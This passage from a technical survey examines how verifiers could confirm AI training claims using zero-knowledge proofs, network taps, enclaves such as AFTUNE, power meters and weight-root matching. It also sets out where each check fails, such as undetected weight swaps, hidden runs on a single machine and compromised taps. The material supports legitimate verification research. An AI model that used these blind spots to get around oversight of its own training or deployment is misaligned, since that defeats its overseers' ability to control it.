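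Their method can still remove one motive for a swap. If trainer B used the test questions to inflate its score, an auditor who writes new questions after the commitment will get a fairer result. The auditor can also ask for the model's loss on a text that the trainer may have used secretly, though this check has the same weaknesses as other memory tests.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to prove which dataset a model was trained on without proving how it was trained. In their example, a doctor asks a language model about a hospital's patients and wants to know that the answer comes from a model trained on that hospital's approved records. The system links the answer to signed information about the dataset and to a commitment to the model's weights. Producing the proof takes less than a second.

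The authors describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if they are right, the model could also have been exposed to other records. A trainer could use the hospital's dataset for most of the run and undeclared data for the rest, or load weights from another model and then train on the approved records. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, so neither swap would make it fail.

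Namazi and colleagues point out that a proof of training shows that a model came from a committed dataset, but not that anyone approved the dataset. If the hospital signed the dataset root before training, the verifier could check the signature against the root in the proof. The hospital's approval would then apply to the exact records that the proof covers.

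## Linking the proved run to the machines and to the released model

Suppose trainer B carries out its declared run as promised and proves all 1,000 steps, but also trains a second model on the undeclared test questions and releases that one instead. Every check on the record still passes, because the record accurately describes the declared run.

Replays and proofs can show that the recorded computation is correct. But because the trainer supplies the records, they can't show that this computation was the only training the trainer did or that it produced the model people are using.

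### Claims about a model and claims about a facility

"This model came from this data" is a claim about a model, so it doesn't matter which machines did the work. To support the claim, the trainer needs a correct record from the initial commitment to the final weight root, and that root must match the model in use. If trainer B releases its second model, the weights won't match the final root, so the claim fails.

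A record of the declared run can't support the claim that a facility trained nothing else, because a hidden run leaves that record unchanged. To check that claim, the verifier needs evidence from the machines themselves.

Baker and colleagues call this second task compute accounting and separate it from the search for undeclared data centers. They point out that a violator has to defeat only one part of a verification system, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. But a verifier with a narrow question does not need every part. A scientist who wants to know whether a model saw the test questions needs only the claim about the model, while a government that wants to know whether a rival has trained a forbidden model needs the claim about every facility where that could have happened.

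### Recording the traffic between machines

A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, often eight to a machine, and the machines constantly exchange data. In one common arrangement, they send each other their shares of the weights before computing a layer and add up their gradients over the network after the backward pass. The traffic therefore contains the weights and gradients the run is actually using.

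Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the verifier to install a device called a tap on these links. The tap copies the messages, removes the parts of each packet that change from one transmission to the next, and hashes the rest into a Merkle tree. This produces the traffic fingerprint included in each entry of the trainer's hash chain. The verifier receives hashes, not the weights themselves.

As a stopgap, the authors suggest a programmable network card that does the hashing and signs the result. Trainers could use such cards in existing clusters, but the verifier would have to trust the card's software and its maker. The authors consider this weaker than a tap that the verifier owns.

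Check (e) in the two-machine example uses this record to look for machine 1's activation of 6 in its message to machine 2. The specification determines where in the message the number belongs. If machine 1 sent a 2, the trainer can't open the tap's root to a 6 at that position.

A tap has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second across a cluster, so it uses SHA-256 instead of the slower Poseidon. Opening the tap's root takes about 2 to 8 million constraints if the tap hashes messages in pieces of 16 to 64 kilobytes. At the paper's assumed speed, this takes 2 to 8 seconds on one GPU.

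How much this helps against a weight swap depends on what the trainer records. Suppose the trainer swaps the weights at step 40,000 of a 100,000-step run but publishes the record of an honest run. The real messages then differ from the recorded computation in all 60,000 remaining steps, and ten random checks would miss this only about once in 10,000 attempts. If the trainer records the swapped weights instead, the later messages match the record. The only false transition is then at step 40,000, and the verifier still has to check that step to find it.

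### Counting the communications

The tap can also count exchanges between machines. If the specification calls for 400 exchanges in each step and the trainer declares 1,000 steps, the tap should count 400,000. If it counts 600,000, the machines have done 500 steps' worth of communication not accounted for in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that this comparison needs no cryptographic proof. A model with more layers than declared would also produce more traffic.

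The count reveals extra work but not wrong work, because replacing a batch with another of the same size doesn't change the count. Honest trainers can also exceed the expected count. They repeat steps when they resume from a saved state after a machine fails, and they rerun steps to answer the verifier's checks. The verifier therefore needs a log of restarts and replays before it treats a surplus as a hidden run.

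A tap between machines can't record traffic inside a machine, where GPUs exchange data over separate, faster links. If a run splits each layer across the eight GPUs of one machine, the tap misses the messages between those GPUs. It also misses any job that runs entirely on one machine. This gap is small for detecting whether a facility secretly pre-trained a leading model, which takes thousands of GPUs, but it is more serious if the verifier also cares about short fine-tuning runs.

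### The parts nobody has built

The blueprint relies heavily on the tap, and much of it is still a research plan. Commercial taps exist, but the blueprint calls for an open design that hashes at least 400 gigabits per second, has formally verified circuits and reveals any tampering. The network card isn't ready either. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 hashes about 10 gigabytes per second in software, which the blueprint describes as marginal for this purpose, and nobody has specified the full procedure for the card's signed reports.

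It is harder to work out which bytes sent over the network correspond to which numbers in the model. Suppose three machines hold gradients of 2, 3 and 4 and add them in a ring. One message may contain 5, the sum of the first two, which isn't any machine's own gradient. The layout of the messages also depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication library, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same. The authors suggest a modified library, a small program that copies messages in a standard format, or an official mode from NVIDIA. They count this among the three problems most likely to delay the whole design.

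The tap's hashes are useful only if a rerun produces the same messages. In the paper's tests, sums computed across two machines came out identical at every size, from 32 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. Within a single machine, sums above 128 megabytes varied except under settings that reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent.

They also leave open what happens if someone compromises the tap or the tap colludes with the trainer. In their formal model, the tap mixes a secret key into its hashes so that the verifier can't confirm guesses about the traffic. The verifier must therefore install a device that keeps a secret from the verifier, and both sides need a reason to trust it.

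### Processors that sign what they compute

A processor could itself record the data and weights as it uses them. Many processors already offer a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Through remote attestation, the processor can then sign a statement identifying the program that ran.

Baker and colleagues describe how AI chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model. If the chips signed one for every training step, the verifier could check them all and find even a single false transition without replaying any training. That would give the coverage of a complete zero-knowledge proof without the computation needed to produce one. If the chips' basic software also made it impossible to skip or delete a certificate, the certificates would also support claims about the facility. Developers have released a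 limited version of these certificates as open-source software, but the comprehensive version is only an outline.

The verifier then has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and trust that the chip can resist attacks by an owner who has it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Software updates often can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million data-center GPUs, roughly the number NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

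### AFTUNE: an enclave that checks afterward

AFTUNE, the fine-tuning audit system built by Jin and colleagues, has lighter hardware requirements: training runs on ordinary GPUs, and the provider computes the hashes itself. The provider publishes the hash of the base model before it has a contract with the client, and the client hashes its own training data. After training, an enclave on the provider's premises checks and recomputes the blocks that the client selects, and the client never sees the weights. Each block covers a group of layers over a group of steps.

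Dividing the work this way saves a lot of time. Training a small image model entirely inside a processor's enclave took 31 times as long as normal, and the language models didn't fit. With AFTUNE, the enclave needed only 16 gigabytes of memory.

For an 8-billion-weight model trained on 2,048 examples, a client that checks 20 percent of the blocks has a calculated 87 percent chance of detecting a replacement of all the layers at one step. The chance rises to 98 percent if each block has two layers instead of four. These rates apply to a run of only 128 steps, and checking a fifth of a long pre-training run would take a great deal of computation.

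The paper also suggests catching this kind of swap more efficiently by checking one group of layers at every step. If a swap replaces every layer, any group will expose it, so the client can't miss it by choosing the wrong step. With eight groups, the client checks an eighth of the run. In a model with 126 layers, checking one randomly chosen layer at every step would take less than 1 percent of the work of recomputing the run. Spending the same effort on whole steps would give the client about a 1 percent chance of catching the swap.

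This is a large improvement for a verifier mainly worried about a complete weight swap. It works only if the trainer commits to each layer's inputs, outputs, gradients, weights and optimizer memory, and the verifier gets this data before the trainer deletes it. It is much less effective against smaller changes. A swap confined to one of 126 layers would have less than a 1 percent chance of being detected.

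The enclave's speed is another constraint. Recomputing one block of four layers and eight steps took 48 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model. Checking one block for each eight-step stretch of the 128-step run would take about 13 minutes, whereas the training itself took 76 seconds. Several enclaves could share the work.

AFTUNE's guarantee depends on the enclave. The paper tests AFTUNE with Intel's technology and treats attacks on the enclave as out of scope, so the guarantee offers little to a client who distrusts Intel or thinks the provider could break into its own processor.

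### Taps without a chip that both sides trust

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that rival governments will never agree on a complex chip that both can trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The draft therefore gives each side its own devices. The verifier's tap hashes all the traffic in and out of a group of AI machines. A splitter made of fused glass fiber sends a copy of the tap's output to the trainer, who recomputes the hashes and confirms that the tap reveals nothing else. When the verifier selects part of the record, the original data goes into a sealed room in the trainer's data center. At least three separate computers, trusted by the trainer, the verifier and a third party, analyze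 it there, and no result leaves the room unless they agree.

The fast AI chips used for the replay don't have to be trusted. A simple trusted device gives a chip the inputs of a computation but withholds the result that the trainer claimed, so the chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues place their taps between the training machines. The draft places its taps at the edge of a group of chips, because the links inside the group carry far more data. Edge taps work well for monitoring a model that answers users, since a few hundred chips can run such a model on their own. Monitoring training requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the internal links that record random samples.

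A tap at the cluster's boundary would give the verifier another way to find some weight swaps. Weights trained elsewhere have to enter the cluster, and for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B they take up about 810 gigabytes. If those weights made up 1 percent of the incoming data, about 460 random checks of that data would have a 99 percent chance of finding part of them, even if the verifier never selected the training step where the swap happened. The tap wouldn't help if the second model was trained inside the same cluster.

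The draft proposes resource accounting to find work hidden inside the boundary. The verifier works out how much memory and computation the declared jobs need, then compares this with the hardware's capacity. The verifier could also fill the machines' memory with random data and request random pieces of it, which would show that nothing else remained there. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the drives would take hours. Some of these tests require a network probe that can tell one server's memory from another's, and the draft's author knows of no demonstration of this.

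One commenter on the draft argued that exact replay would force developers to rebuild and freeze their entire software stack. The author replied with tests showing that inference is usually reproducible under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Measurements by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues weaken the objection for one training setup, but not for the many others that a large data center might run. The author suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

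Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of taps but would combine them with other evidence:

| Evidence | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of code and data | Severe security problems; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | Analyzing the traffic well enough to rule out undeclared work |
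| Power meters and other sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Estimating how much power the declared work should use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Need little new technology | Depend on people who may stay loyal or lie |

The verifier would use the power meters alongside replays on trusted machines. If the declared jobs should draw 60 percent of a cluster's maximum power and the meters record 90 percent, the verifier has a discrepancy to investigate. Small jobs would fall within the margin of error, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

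### Matching the model in use to the final root

The last link is easy to check if the trainer releases the weights. The verifier hashes them in the agreed order and compares the result with the final weight root. The comparison would immediately expose trainer B's second model.

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model, often with reinforcement learning, and may round its weights to a more compact format. Each change produces a different root, so the verifier needs a linked record of every later stage. Rounding is simple to repeat, but the blueprint doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

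If the weights stay secret, the trainer can prove facts about the weights behind the final root. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents an early scheme for this, ZkAudit. The trainer first publishes hashes of the dataset and final weights and proves in zero knowledge that honest training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later send a function to run on the data and weights, such as a search for particular test questions. The trainer returns the answer with another proof.

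In ZkAudit, the training proof and the audit proof each hash the weights internally, and the verifier checks that the hashes match. Without this check, a trainer could prove that it trained one model and then use another to answer the audit. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against harmful records in the committed data.

Later work mostly develops one half of this scheme or the other. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* groups ZkAudit with Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that the training of a decision tree respected a fairness rule. The later system zkLLMPoT proves test results for a committed language model but doesn't cover its training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to add proofs of the finished model's properties, such as its benchmark score, to the end of their hash chain.

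A proof about committed weights doesn't show that a company uses those weights to answer its customers. To show that, the verifier has to check ordinary answers, chosen after the company has committed to them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates the computing this would need with zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 13-billion-weight model's calculation for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hundred GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of that day's answers came from other weights, even if the company handled 17 billion requests. The draft estimates that a model 100 times as large would need ten times as many GPUs. These proofs use rounded whole-number arithmetic, so they don't exactly reproduce the calculation that produced the customer's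 answer.

AFTUNE can also check answers. The provider hashes the activations between groups of layers for each request, and the enclave later recomputes a group that the client selects. Recording this made responses from the two language models 4 to 15 percent slower, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. But Jin and colleagues found that rounding differences in 16-bit arithmetic were large enough to hide changes that altered the answer. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which use twice the memory.

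An enclave can also connect a safety test to the final root. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which a benchmark runs inside an enclave that signs a statement identifying the model it tested. If the statement includes the model's weight root, the verifier can compare that root with the final root in the training record. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used similar hardware to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

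### How far to rely on hardware

The case for hardware is strongest for claims about a facility, because even a perfect cryptographic proof covers only the computation that the trainer chose to prove. Evidence of any other computation has to come from the chips, the cables, the power supply or the people in the building.

For claims about a model, hardware mainly saves computation. A complete zero-knowledge proof and a matching final root would be enough without it, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a leading model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on auditing AI systems, recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand when the parties want to trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they already accept the hardware. A company checking its cloud provider may well accept it, but two rival governments probably wouldn't.

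Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue against dedicated verification chips because a handful of companies control the designs and a new chip would take six to ten years to reach regulators. But their own design needs a tap that doesn't exist. The verifier has better reason to trust a tap than a whole AI chip, because the tap does one simple job and the verifier can supply and replace it. If the tap fails, though, all the protocol's remaining evidence comes from the trainer.

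The verifier can reduce this risk by combining methods that fail for different reasons. If a tap and a power meter each had a 90 percent chance of revealing a hidden run, and their failures were independent, both would miss it only 1 percent of the time. Two enclaves with the same flaw would not reduce the risk in this way, because one attack could defeat both.

None of these devices covers a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. The low-trust draft leaves chip tracking outside its design, though its author agreed that it was essential when a commenter raised this problem. Baker and colleagues would look for undeclared sites with satellite images, supplier records, inspections, interviews and intelligence. A trainer's hash chain can't help find such sites, but it can still show that a particular released model did not come from the declared run.
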